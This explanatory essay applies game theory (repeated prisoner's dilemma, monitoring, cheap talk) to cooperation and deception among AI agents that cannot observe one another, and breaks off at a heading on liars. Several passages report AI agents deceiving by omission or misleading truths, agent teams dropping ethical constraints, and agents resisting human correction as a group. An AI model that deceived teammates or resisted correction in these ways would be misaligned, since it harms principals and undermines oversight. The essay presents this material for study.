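# Cooperation and deception among AI agents that cannot fully observe one another

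## What agents hide from one another and why it matters for alignment

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and an AI agent here is a language model that acts through tools or messages. When several agents share an environment, each usually sees only part of what is going on, including only part of what the others know, want and have done. This is called partial observability. It matters for AI safety because companies now run language models in teams, and an agent that deceives its teammates can look to them just like one that cooperates.

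A delivery agent, for example, might have to choose between a north road and a south road without seeing either. It relies on reports from four scouts, whose views partly overlap and one of whom may be lying. If two scouts disagree about the north bridge, the agent knows that one report is false but not which. A third report on the bridge reveals the false one, provided that the honest scouts make no mistakes. If only one scout has looked, the agent has no other report to check against. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) puts language models in the delivery agent's role in nearly this set-up.

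### World, actions, goals

The delivery agent doesn't know whether the north road is clear. This uncertainty about the state of the world would be a problem even if every scout were honest, because someone still has to collect scattered facts and weigh them. The problem is worse when the better-informed party can gain from deception. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a used car. The seller of a sound car wants to reveal its condition, but the buyer can't take the seller's word for it, so a sale that would have benefited both falls through.

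The agent also doesn't know what the scouts did. If a report turns out wrong, the scout may have driven to the bridge before the traffic changed, or it may never have gone. If the agent punishes every wrong report, it will punish honest scouts, but if it forgives them all, the scouts have no reason to make the trip. Game theorists call what agents learn about each other's past actions "monitoring", and poor monitoring makes promises hard to enforce.

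Scouts may also hide their goals. A scout that wants the delivery to arrive and one working for a rival may send identical reports for weeks. This kind of hidden characteristic is called a type. A good record is weak evidence of a scout's type if a hostile scout would have built the same record while waiting for an important delivery to sabotage. Hidden goals can also cause harm when no one is hostile. When two bargainers don't know how much the other values a deal, each has to weigh a better demand against the risk of refusal, and sometimes both ask for too much and lose the deal. Hammond and colleagues point out that such failures come from incentives rather than a lack of skill, so more capable AI may not remove them.

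### When there is something to gain from hiding

Whether an agent will exploit another's ignorance depends on the payoffs. The standard example of a bad case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the payoff table gives the first agent's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
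|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

With these payoffs, defecting always earns an agent 1 more than cooperating (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1) and lowers the other agent's payoff by 3. Two agents that care only about their own payoff and meet once will therefore both defect and get 0, though each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

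Now suppose two cars meet on a road with no markings. Each driver gets 2 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. This is a game of common interest, because each outcome gives both drivers the same payoff. They may still choose different sides, since both keeping left is as good as both keeping right. But neither has any reason to lie. A driver who says "I'll keep left" wants to be believed, and the other driver benefits from believing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the other agent's cooperation is worth 3 to the sender whatever the sender then does, so a cooperator and a defector have the same reason to promise cooperation.

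Most real situations lie between these two. They are mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is a harsh example.

### A formal model

A partially observable stochastic game puts all of this in one framework. For $m$ agents it consists of:

- a set $S$ of states of the world;
- for each agent $i$, a set $A^i$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^m)$, which give the chance that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take those actions;
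- for each agent, a set $\Omega^i$ of observations, with probabilities $O(o^1, \dots, o^m \mid a^1, \dots, a^m, s')$ that the agents observe $o^1, \dots, o^m$ after the move;
- for each agent, a reward $R^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^m)$.

An agent chooses its next action using a policy $\delta^i$ that depends only on its observations so far, $o^i_1, \dots, o^i_t$. The state of the world $s$ and the other agents' past actions are hidden from the agent to the extent that $o^i$ doesn't reveal them. The usual way to model hidden goals is to make each agent's type part of the state and let only that agent observe it. A repeated two-agent prisoner's dilemma needs only one state. The table above gives the rewards, and each agent observes a possibly garbled signal of the other's last move.

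Conflicting rewards are not the only source of difficulty, because even agents with one shared goal cannot, in general, simply compute the best joint plan and follow it. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies the case in which all the $R^i$ are the same function. A central planner with full knowledge of the model can work out every agent's policy in advance, so the agents are on their own only when they act. The problem is to decide whether some joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least $K$ over $T$ steps, where $T$ is smaller than the number of states.

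For two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time (this is proven), and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. The same problem is P-complete for one agent that sees the whole state, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists. For one agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time. Adding a second agent with its own view therefore makes planning much harder, even when the agents share the same goals.

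Counting policies helps show why. With two possible observations per step and five steps, an agent can have 62 different histories. If it has two actions to choose from after each history, it has $2^{62}$ policies, and a pair of such agents has $2^{124}$ joint policies, about $2 \times 10^{37}$. A single agent can summarize its history as a set of probabilities over states and plan from those. With two agents that isn't enough, because the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen.

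The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two positions on a grid and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its own position. The pair loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same properly matched tiling. Since neither agent knows the other's position, they can be sure of losing nothing only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the entire grid. The game takes very few steps, but the agents' plan has to cover a grid exponentially larger than the game's description.

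This is a worst-case result about exact optima, so it doesn't rule out good approximate plans, and many particular problems will be easier. If the agents could share every observation instantly and without penalty, the problem would reduce to the single-agent case. A group with a limited view therefore depends heavily on honest reports, but agents in a mixed-motive game may have reason to mislead one another.

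### Alignment at two levels

In the narrow sense, an agent is aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it represents. A separate question is whether the joint behaviour of a group of agents serves everyone it affects, including people whom no agent represents.

Even if each agent is aligned with its own principal, the group can produce a result that is bad for all the principals. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player is an agent that perfectly obeys a principal who wants that player's payoff to be as high as possible. Both agents defect, and both principals get 0, which is less than they would have got if both agents had cooperated.

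Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, formally separate the two questions as control (does the agent act in line with its principal's preferences?) and cooperation (do the agents work well together?). In their running example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a seafront road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces that value by 3 each on the motorway or 2 each on the seafront. Even if each car maximises exactly what its passenger wants, the motorway is its better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they had split up, the average would have been 4. The paper also shows that the principals' loss can be arbitrarily large in a game's only equilibrium, even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always makes its best response. Conversely, agents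 may cooperate smoothly in pursuit of something that no principal wanted.

These examples involve principals whose interests differ, but groups of agents can also go wrong when they all work for the same principal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but followed their ethical specifications less closely. Partial views seem to be part of the cause. In the transcripts, agents that worked on a narrow piece of the task dropped constraints that applied to the whole. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), cites a result that agents can resist human correction as a group even when each one accepts it individually.

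*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that aligning the collective isn't enough either, because the institutions and incentives around it still change. This is a position paper, and the claim is hard to test. Its warning about hindsight seems more useful. If every harmful outcome counts as proof of misalignment, calling a system misaligned explains nothing, so one has to define the target before looking at the results, which for a group means saying whose interests count.

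### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by the agents' goals and whether the agents were meant to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one demonstration, they trained two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on the driving rules of different countries, so one moved right to yield to ambulances and the other moved left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

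Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome of a mixed-motive game where another outcome would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. Mutual defection is a simple example, because both agents get 0 when they could each get 2 by cooperating. Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group have reason not to want. If the two players in the table are shops and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, their customers are better off when both defect.

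Because the scheme classifies joint outcomes, it can miss successful exploitation, which matters for the study of deception. When one agent defects on a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the victim gets −1. Every outcome that is better for the victim is worse for the defector, so this isn't conflict by the definition above, and it isn't miscoordination or collusion either. Yet the pair's total has fallen from 4 to 2, and one has to look at each agent's payoff to see the exploitation.

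A remedy for one failure can also make another more likely. Anderson argues that training agents to defer to their teammates makes collusion easier, and that training them to resist exploitation may make them fight.

### Error, concealment and strategic deception

Suppose one of the scouts reports that the north bridge is open when it is closed. If it misread a sign, it made an error, because it did not mean to report something false. A scout that knows about the closure and says nothing is concealing it. Concealment need not deceive anyone. For example, when a negotiator keeps its lowest acceptable price to itself, the other side knows that it doesn't know that price.

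Strategic deception means causing another agent to hold a false belief because that belief serves one's own goal. Suppose a scout wants a truck to get stuck at a bridge that is shut. The scout could lie to the driver about the bridge, or say nothing if it expects the driver to take silence to mean the road is open. It could also mislead the driver with a true statement, such as "traffic on the north road is very light", when the traffic is light because the bridge is shut.

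*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three pieces of evidence before calling a language model's output strategic: that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the listener as a way to advance that objective, and that it selected the output on that basis. In the paper's example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts and produce something plausible, it may have learned in training that people reward agreement, or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. The wording is the same in all three cases, so reading it more closely won't distinguish them. A better test is to change what the model stands to gain and see whether the claim changes, or to compare the claim with the model's private reasoning and later actions.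 None of these tests is conclusive, and some cases will have more than one cause.

The distinction between honest errors and lies matters to anyone relying on the reports. A scout that is mistaken a tenth of the time is still worth listening to, because honest errors tend to occur regardless of how important a delivery is, whereas a scout that lies equally often can choose to do so when the delivery is important.

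Existing tests focus on false statements, though. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deceptive output and found that all 50 test for false statements, nine test for omissions, and only three touch on misleading truths. That is a serious gap for work on groups of agents. In *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) had language-model agents gather resources in a simulated world and found that almost all the deception they planned in advance consisted of staying silent, which no check on their messages can detect.

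There are five kinds of evidence about how agents behave under these conditions. Game theory derives what follows from stated assumptions. Laboratory experiments show what people do when real money is at stake, and experiments with language models put AI agents in similar situations. Incident records and market data come from systems in actual use, without experimental controls. Trials of remedies test whether changing rules, information or training restores cooperation and honesty.

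## Cooperation in theory when actions are seen imperfectly

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. But this threat only works if the other agent can find out about the defection.

### When every move is visible

The easiest case is two agents that repeatedly play the earlier prisoner's dilemma and see each other's moves perfectly. Each still gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other agent gets −1. Each agent discounts the future by a factor $d$ between 0 and 1, so a payoff of 2 in the next round is worth $2d$ now. The factor $d$ can also represent the chance that there will be another round.

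An agent with a trigger strategy cooperates until it learns of a defection and then retaliates. Under grim trigger, the harshest version, it defects forever. If both agents use grim trigger, cooperating is worth $2 + 2d + 2d^2 + \dots = 2/(1-d)$ to each. A defector gets 3 in that round and 0 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if $2/(1-d) \ge 3$, which means $d \ge 1/3$. The threat is credible because an agent that expects the other to defect forever can do no better than to defect too.

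The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, generalises this result. Roughly, if players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself with all the others working against it. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 0.

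The folk theorem also allows some unattractive arrangements. Suppose agent B cooperates in every round, while agent A cooperates only in every other round. A averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5, but B accepts this because the alternative is permanent mutual defection. With grim trigger as the threat, this is an equilibrium for any $d$ above about 0.77. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, for every $d$. So the folk theorem shows that patient agents can cooperate, but not that they will, or that the terms will be fair if they do.

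### A bad signal that nobody caused

Now suppose that neither agent sees the other's move, but both see the same signal, either good or bad, after each round. The signal is bad with probability $e$ if both cooperated and with a higher probability $q$ if one defected. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) presents a game with these payoffs as a partnership, in which each partner either makes an effort or shirks and both see how the joint work turned out. The figures in the payoff table are now averages. What a partner receives in a round depends only on its own effort and the signal, so it cannot learn more about the other partner's effort from its earnings than from the signal.

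Let both agents cooperate at first and defect forever after the first bad signal. Write $V$ for an agent's discounted average payoff per round, scaled so that a steady 2 has the value 2. The current round then has weight $1-d$ and the future has weight $d$. Cooperation survives the round with probability $1-e$, and otherwise the future is worth 0, so

$$V = 2(1-d) + d(1-e)V, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = \frac{2(1-d)}{1-d(1-e)}.$$

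An agent that defects once gets 3 instead of 2 in the current round, but cooperation now survives only with probability $1-q$. Defecting doesn't pay if

$$d(q-e)V \ge 1-d.$$

The left side is the added risk of a collapse times the value that a collapse destroys, and the right side is the immediate gain of 1, weighted by $1-d$. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives

$$d \ge \frac{1}{1+2q-3e}.$$

With perfect monitoring, $e=0$ and $q=1$, and the condition is again $d \ge 1/3$. With $e=0.1$ and $q=0.5$, the agents need a discount factor of at least $1/1.7$, or about 0.59. The right side is below 1 only if $q$ exceeds $1.5e$; otherwise, no amount of patience is enough. For example, the threat fails for every $d$ if false alarms occur in 10% of cooperative rounds and a defection raises the chance of a bad signal only to 14%.

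Even where the threat deters cheating, it lowers the agents' payoffs. At $d=0.9$, with the same $e$ and $q$ as before, the average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.05, although nobody cheats. The first false alarm comes after ten rounds on average and ends cooperation for good. More patience lowers the average further, since patient agents give more weight to the mutual defection that follows. At $d=0.99$ the average payoff is only 0.18.

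One fix is to punish for a shorter time. If the agents defect for two rounds after a bad signal and then start afresh, the average at $d=0.9$ rises to 1.71. One round would be too short, because an agent would then gain by defecting. The agents could also keep the permanent punishment but use a public lottery to decide whether a bad signal triggers it. At $d=0.9$, triggering it after about one bad signal in six is just enough to deter defection.

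| Response to a bad signal | Average payoff at $d=0.9$ | Average payoff at $d=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Defect forever | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| Defect for two rounds | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| Defect forever, with the lowest probability that deters cheating | 1.75 | 1.75 |

With these signals, no scheme that always punishes both agents together can give each agent more than 1.75 per round on average. A defection gains the defector 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.4, so deterring it requires that a bad signal lower each agent's payoff by at least $1/0.4 = 2.5$. But one cooperative round in ten also ends in a bad signal, so each agent loses at least 0.25 per round on average to false alarms.

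### Price wars without cheating

In the standard economic application, the agents are firms in a cartel. They earn the most together by restricting output to keep the price high, but each firm could earn more by secretly producing extra. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) assumes that firms see the market price but not one another's output or the level of demand, so a low price could result from either overproduction or weak demand.

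The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all raise output for a fixed number of periods to the level that each would choose if it ignored the future, and then they restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes such a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the gain from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war, so no firm wants to exceed its share. But a drop in demand can also push the price below the trigger, so price wars sometimes break out even though every firm kept to the agreement.

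Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so a low price is evidence only about demand. Carrying out the punishment is still rational, because a firm that keeps restricting its output while the others flood the market loses money. And if the firms routinely excused low prices, none of them would have a reason to restrict output.

In Green and Porter's model, price wars are part of how a successful cartel works. Many observers had taken recurrent price wars as a sign that attempts at collusion kept failing, and concluded that regulators could leave the industry alone. More generally, I think an outsider who can judge a group only by its results can't conclude from a burst of conflict that someone cheated or that the collusion is over.

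The firms also earn more overall if they give up some profit in normal periods, because this weakens the temptation to cheat and lets them make price wars rarer and shorter.

### Knowing whom to punish

Green and Porter's firms cannot single out a suspected cheat, and neither can the two partners, because a bad signal is equally likely whichever partner shirked. Every punishment therefore also harms those who did nothing wrong and lowers the group's total payoff.

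Better signals can avoid most of this loss. Suppose customers complain about a particular partner, and shirking by A makes complaints about A more likely but not complaints about B. After a complaint about A, the pair can keep cooperating but rearrange later rounds in B's favour. This deters A from shirking, and B gains what A loses. The pair can make room for such transfers by aiming slightly below the maximum, say at 1.95 each. The transfers can be small when the agents are patient. At $d=0.99$, with complaints as informative as the signals above, lowering A's average future payoff by about 0.025 is enough.

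*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin 2008, first published in 1994) proves a general version of the folk theorem for players who see only a noisy public signal. If they discount the future little enough, they can achieve, or come as close as they like to, any payoffs that the ordinary folk theorem allows. The central condition is that deviations by different players can be told apart, meaning that there are combinations of actions from which no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another. A signal with only two values, good and bad, is usually too coarse to meet this condition.

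The theorem holds the quality of the signal fixed as $d$ approaches 1, which can mislead. If two agents start interacting every minute instead of every hour, $d$ rises because the next round matters almost as much as the present one. But a minute's work also reveals less than an hour's. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) study discounting and monitoring together. They derive a limit on the strength of the players' incentives, given their discounting, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium. Roughly, information has to arrive quickly compared with the rate at which the agents discount the future, so speeding up the interaction doesn't help by itself.

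### When each agent sees a different signal

So far both agents have seen the same signal, so each knew when the other was about to punish. Under private monitoring they lose this common knowledge, because each sees a signal that the other does not. Suppose A gets a signal about B that is bad with probability 0.1 if B cooperated and 0.5 if B defected. B gets a similar signal about A, and the errors in the two signals are independent.

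Grim trigger now breaks down. Suppose both agents are supposed to cooperate in the first round, and A sees a bad signal. A expects B to have followed the strategy, so A attributes the signal to noise. A also believes that B saw a good signal with probability 0.9 and will probably go on cooperating. A would believe the same after a good signal, so if cooperating is A's best choice after a good signal, it is also the best choice after a bad one, and A won't punish. B can foresee this and defect in the first round without penalty. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021) describes this problem and the standard solution, which is to have players randomise between cooperating and defecting, so that a bad signal carries some information about what the other player did.

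Another solution makes beliefs irrelevant. Suppose $d=0.9$ and both agents follow these rules:

- An agent that is cooperating switches to defecting with probability 5/9 after a bad signal, and otherwise continues.
- An agent that is defecting switches back to cooperating with probability 5/9 after a good signal, and otherwise continues.

Whether it cooperates or defects, an agent can expect an average of 1.75 against a partner that is currently cooperating and 1.25 against one that is currently defecting. The agent therefore doesn't need to guess what its partner has seen, and it cannot do better by breaking the rules. If both start by cooperating, each gets 1.75, the same as with the best shared punishment based on a public signal.

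Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove a folk theorem using strategies that still work when monitoring is private. When players are patient and their private signals are accurate enough, they can achieve any payoffs that the ordinary theorem allows. The strategies are simple enough for a machine with a few internal states and a source of randomness to carry out.

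These equilibria are fragile because an agent that is exactly indifferent has no positive reason to cooperate, and a slight change in its partner's behaviour can make defecting the better choice. In the example, if the partner punishes only half of the bad signals instead of five in nine, always defecting earns 1.83, while always cooperating earns 1.77. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) proves that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) also shows that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, such strategies cannot produce a full folk theorem, even as the noise vanishes.

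*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) uses more elaborate strategies than earlier work to prove a folk theorem for almost all two-player games, provided that each player's signal can take enough different values. The players don't need to exchange messages, though messages can make cooperation easier. A working paper by Sugaya (2011) has a version for any number of players.

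One technique in this literature is to judge a partner on a long block of rounds instead of a single one. With the signals above, an agent that cooperates for 100 rounds will produce about 10 bad signals, and one that defects throughout will produce about 50. A partner that sets the limit at 30 would rarely misjudge either. But an agent that suspects it is well under the limit late in the block can defect safely in the remaining rounds. Much of the difficulty of the proofs comes from closing such loopholes.

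### Strangers in a large group

Two agents that keep meeting can punish each other directly, but in a large group a defector may never knowingly meet its victim again. One example is a group that splits into random pairs each round to play the prisoner's dilemma, where no agent can recognise its partner.

In the early 1990s, the economists Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that cooperation is possible even here if the agents use contagion strategies, in which an agent that sees any defection starts defecting against everyone. Its partners then do the same, and the defection eventually comes back to the agent that started it. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection takes at least ten rounds to reach 1,000 agents. It still spreads fast enough that the patience the agents need increases only with the logarithm of the group's size.

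For comparison, suppose the agents could recognise one another and each punished only those who had cheated it personally. In a group of 1,001, a given pair meets once in 1,000 rounds on average, and the threat of punishment deters cheating only if $d$ is at least 0.998.

Under contagion, a single agent that always defects is enough to make cooperation collapse, as Ellison himself pointed out. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove that the problem is not limited to contagion. They call an agent that always takes the same action a commitment type. If the number of always-defecting agents has a "smooth" probability distribution, then the rational agents in a large anonymous group almost always defect too, in every equilibrium and however patient they are. The distribution is smooth if, for instance, the group is large and each agent independently has a 1%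 chance of being an always-defector.

The proof starts from the fact that a rational agent can always imitate an always-defector. If the group contains $n$ real always-defectors, the imitator makes it behave exactly as if there were $n+1$. The others can respond only to the extent that $n+1$ defectors is a more surprising number than $n$. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure this with a number $\Delta$, the detectability of the deviation. It is the largest difference between the original distribution and the one shifted up by one defector, in the probability they give to any set of counts. The argument then has three steps, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

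1. By imitating, a rational agent gets almost what a real always-defector gets in equilibrium, less at most $\Delta$.
2. In equilibrium, imitation must not pay. So rational agents must already earn at least as much as always-defectors, less $\Delta$.
3. Whenever a rational agent cooperates, an always-defector earns more than it does by at least some amount $c$. Rational agents therefore cannot cooperate often, or they would fall too far behind.

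Rational agents therefore cooperate in at most a share $\frac{1+c}{c}\Delta$ of rounds, with later rounds weighted less. The discount factor doesn't appear in this limit, so more patience doesn't raise it. Better monitoring doesn't raise it either. The theorem holds even if everyone sees every past action, because in an anonymous game the group cannot single out one agent for punishment.

In the usual cases, $\Delta$ is the probability of the most likely number of always-defectors. If a large group has one always-defector on average, $\Delta$ is about $1/e$, or 0.37 (where $e$ is Euler's number, 2.718, not the error rate). If it has 25 on average, no single count is very likely, and $\Delta$ is about 0.08. For the prisoner's dilemma used here, $c$ is about 0.25 in a large group, so the limit is about $5\Delta$.

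| Expected number of always-defectors | Detectability $\Delta$ | Most that rational agents can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | no limit |
| 25 | 0.08 | 40% of rounds |
| 400 | 0.02 | 10% of rounds |
| 2,500 | 0.008 | 4% of rounds |

The phrase "a few bad apples" is a bit strong for this game. Contagion strategies break down when the expected number of players who always defect is just one, but the theorem rules out every other form of cooperation only when there are many more. Those players can still be a tiny share of the group, such as 400 out of 40,000, or 1%.

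The theorem also depends on smoothness. It would not apply if everybody knew that exactly three agents always defect, because a fourth defector would stand out. Nor would it apply to identical copies of one AI model if either all of them always defect or all are willing to cooperate. A copy that is willing to cooperate would then know that the others are too, so a lone defection would stand out.

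The theorem is good news for outsiders when the cooperation is collusion. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the same reasoning to firms that want to restrict output. Some of these firms may produce the ordinary competitive amount because they don't realise that the others are colluding. As the number of firms grows, total industry profits fall to zero.

### When the group can tell its members apart

This theorem depends heavily on anonymity. If agents recognise their partners, each can treat its interactions with each partner as a separate two-player game and defect only against those who have defected on it. An agent that always defects then disrupts cooperation only in its own relationships.

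But *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that recognising defectors isn't always enough. The group must also be able to push a defector's payoff below the group average. This is impossible in games that have a "population dominant" action. An agent that takes such an action always earns more than the average, by a margin proportional to the share of the group doing something else. If some agents always take this action, and their number is again smoothly distributed, nearly everyone in a large group takes it in every equilibrium.

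Their main example is a public good. In each round, every agent either works, which leaves it worse off but benefits all the others, or shirks. Agents can also send each other money, though one cent of every dollar is lost. Even if everyone sees everything, a large group can't keep its members working by paying those who work. An agent that shirks and never sends money still benefits from other agents' work, and nobody can take anything away from it. The agents that fund the rewards end up worse off than those that neither work nor pay. Rational agents therefore do best to pass as shirkers, and the work stops.

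Fines make cooperation among the rational agents possible again, because the group can push an agent that shirks below the average by taking its money without its consent. A rich outsider can also solve the problem by paying each agent that works, if everyone knows that the outsider is rational. If there are many such outsiders, and each might be someone who never pays, the payments stop and the agents stop working.

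### What the theorems assume

These models assume that a rational agent knows the payoffs, the error rates and the probability of each type, correctly predicts the other agents' strategies, and responds optimally to them. These are strong assumptions for people or language models. The theorems also don't explain how agents would find an equilibrium or agree on one among the many that exist. Two agents that know the theory could still fail to cooperate because one uses grim trigger and the other expects to be forgiven after two rounds.

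The game must also have no known last round. If both agents know which round is last, they will defect in it because there is no later cooperation to lose. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This holds for the prisoner's dilemma even when the agents observe each other's actions perfectly.

Both negative theorems about always-defectors require the stakes for each agent to stay limited as the group grows. If each agent's loss from a collapse of cooperation rises quickly with group size, even a tiny chance of causing the collapse might deter an agent from defecting.

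For the study of deception, the largest gap is how the models treat hidden types. The 2023 paper's positive result assumes perfect monitoring, and rational agents identify themselves in the first round by doing something that a commitment type never does. An agent that cooperates once proves that it is not an always-defector, so the others can safely treat it as rational from then on. A saboteur that cooperates until an important moment would pass this test. Private signals would make it even harder to catch, and Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the combination of hidden types and private monitoring as a fairly open area of research.

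## Communication in theory when some speakers lie

Agents that can't watch one another can still exchange messages, such as promises and reports, but these can make up for poor monitoring only if the listener has some reason to believe them. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. How much cheap talk can convey depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, and on how common liars are.

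### An adviser with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. Suppose a scout knows how long the delay on the north road will be, and a driver chooses how much slack to leave in the schedule. The delay $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the driver considers every value equally likely. The driver wants the slack $y$ to match the delay and loses $(y-\theta)^2$. The scout is more cautious and loses $(y-\theta-b)^2$, so it always wants $b$ more slack than the driver. Both know the bias $b$.

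Exact reports don't work here, because if the driver took every figure at face value, the scout would report $\theta+b$ and get the slack it wanted. If the driver subtracted $b$ to correct for this, the scout would add $2b$. At the other extreme, there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the scout's messages are unrelated to the delay and the driver ignores them.

Vague messages can do better than babbling. Suppose the scout says only which of $N$ intervals the delay falls in, and the driver chooses the midpoint of that interval. When the delay lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the scout has to be indifferent between the two midpoints. Otherwise it would name the wrong interval for some delays close to the boundary. This requires each interval to be longer than the one below it by $4b$. If the shortest has length $\ell$, the lengths add up to 1 when

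$$N\ell + 2N(N-1)b = 1.$$

Since $\ell$ must be positive, $N$ informative messages are possible only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$.

For $b = 1/20$, the left side of this inequality is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. The shortest interval has length $2/15$, and each of the others is $1/5$ longer than the one before.

| Message | Delay | Slack the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|
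| Short | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Medium | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| Long | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

If the delay is $7/15$, the scout would like a slack of $31/60$. Reporting "medium" gets it $18/60$ and reporting "long" gets it $44/60$, which are equally far from what it wants. The long interval has to be wide because the scout is tempted to exaggerate the delay. For a smaller delay, claiming "long" would produce more slack than even the scout wants.

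According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the scout in this equilibrium leaves out detail but doesn't lie. Its messages are true, and the driver understands them. The missing detail hurts the scout too. With three messages, the driver's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 under babbling, and the scout's is always $b^2 = 0.0025$ higher than the driver's. If the scout could commit to reporting the exact delay, its loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025.

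An equilibrium with two informative messages exists only if the bias $b$ is less than $1/4$. Once the bias reaches $1/4$, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, even though both agents still agree that a longer delay calls for more slack.

That limit assumes a single message. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, study conversations with several rounds, where the scout can convey some information at biases up to $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35. In one such conversation, the scout first says whether the delay is in a middle range. If it isn't, a lottery that neither agent controls decides whether the scout may go on to say which extreme it is, "very short" or "very long". The chance that the conversation stops early discourages a scout with a middling delay from claiming an extreme one. Even a neutral mediator who relays the messages can't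 help when $b$ is $1/2$ or more.

The theory is less definite about which equilibrium agents will reach, since a babbling equilibrium and a two-message equilibrium also exist at $b = 1/20$. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes an argument for selecting the most informative equilibrium. The argument assumes that higher delays go with higher messages and more slack, and that lying carries a small cost. It also works if the lying cost is replaced by a small chance that the speaker is simply honest and the listener trusting.

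### More topics, listeners and speakers

Cheap talk can convey more when there is more than one thing to discuss. In another example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and wants to sell either one to a buyer who will take at most one. Praising both would be pointless, but the seller can credibly say which is better because it gains nothing by naming the worse one. If the buyer's values for each good and for keeping the money are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this message raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. However, the message is credible only because the seller doesn't care which good it sells, so a slight private preference for one could determine the message instead of quality.

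A second listener can also help. Suppose the scout reports to two drivers and wants 0.3 more slack than one of them and 0.3 less than the other. It can convey nothing to either driver privately, because both biases exceed $1/4$ in size. But if both drivers hear the same report, the scout can state the exact delay and be believed. An exaggeration that moves one driver closer to what the scout wants moves the other further away, and the scout's total loss is lowest when it tells the truth. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, prove that whenever private messages can inform both listeners, public ones can too. They also find cases where combining public and private messages conveys more than either alone.

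With two scouts, the driver can compare reports. In theory, the driver can get the exact truth from both by threatening to choose a slack that both dislike whenever their reports differ. But if the scouts' observations are slightly noisy, honest reports will differ too. Lu (2017) shows that equilibria robust to such noise never reveal everything, and that a listener benefits from consulting speakers whose biases are small and opposite.

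### When some partners are liars

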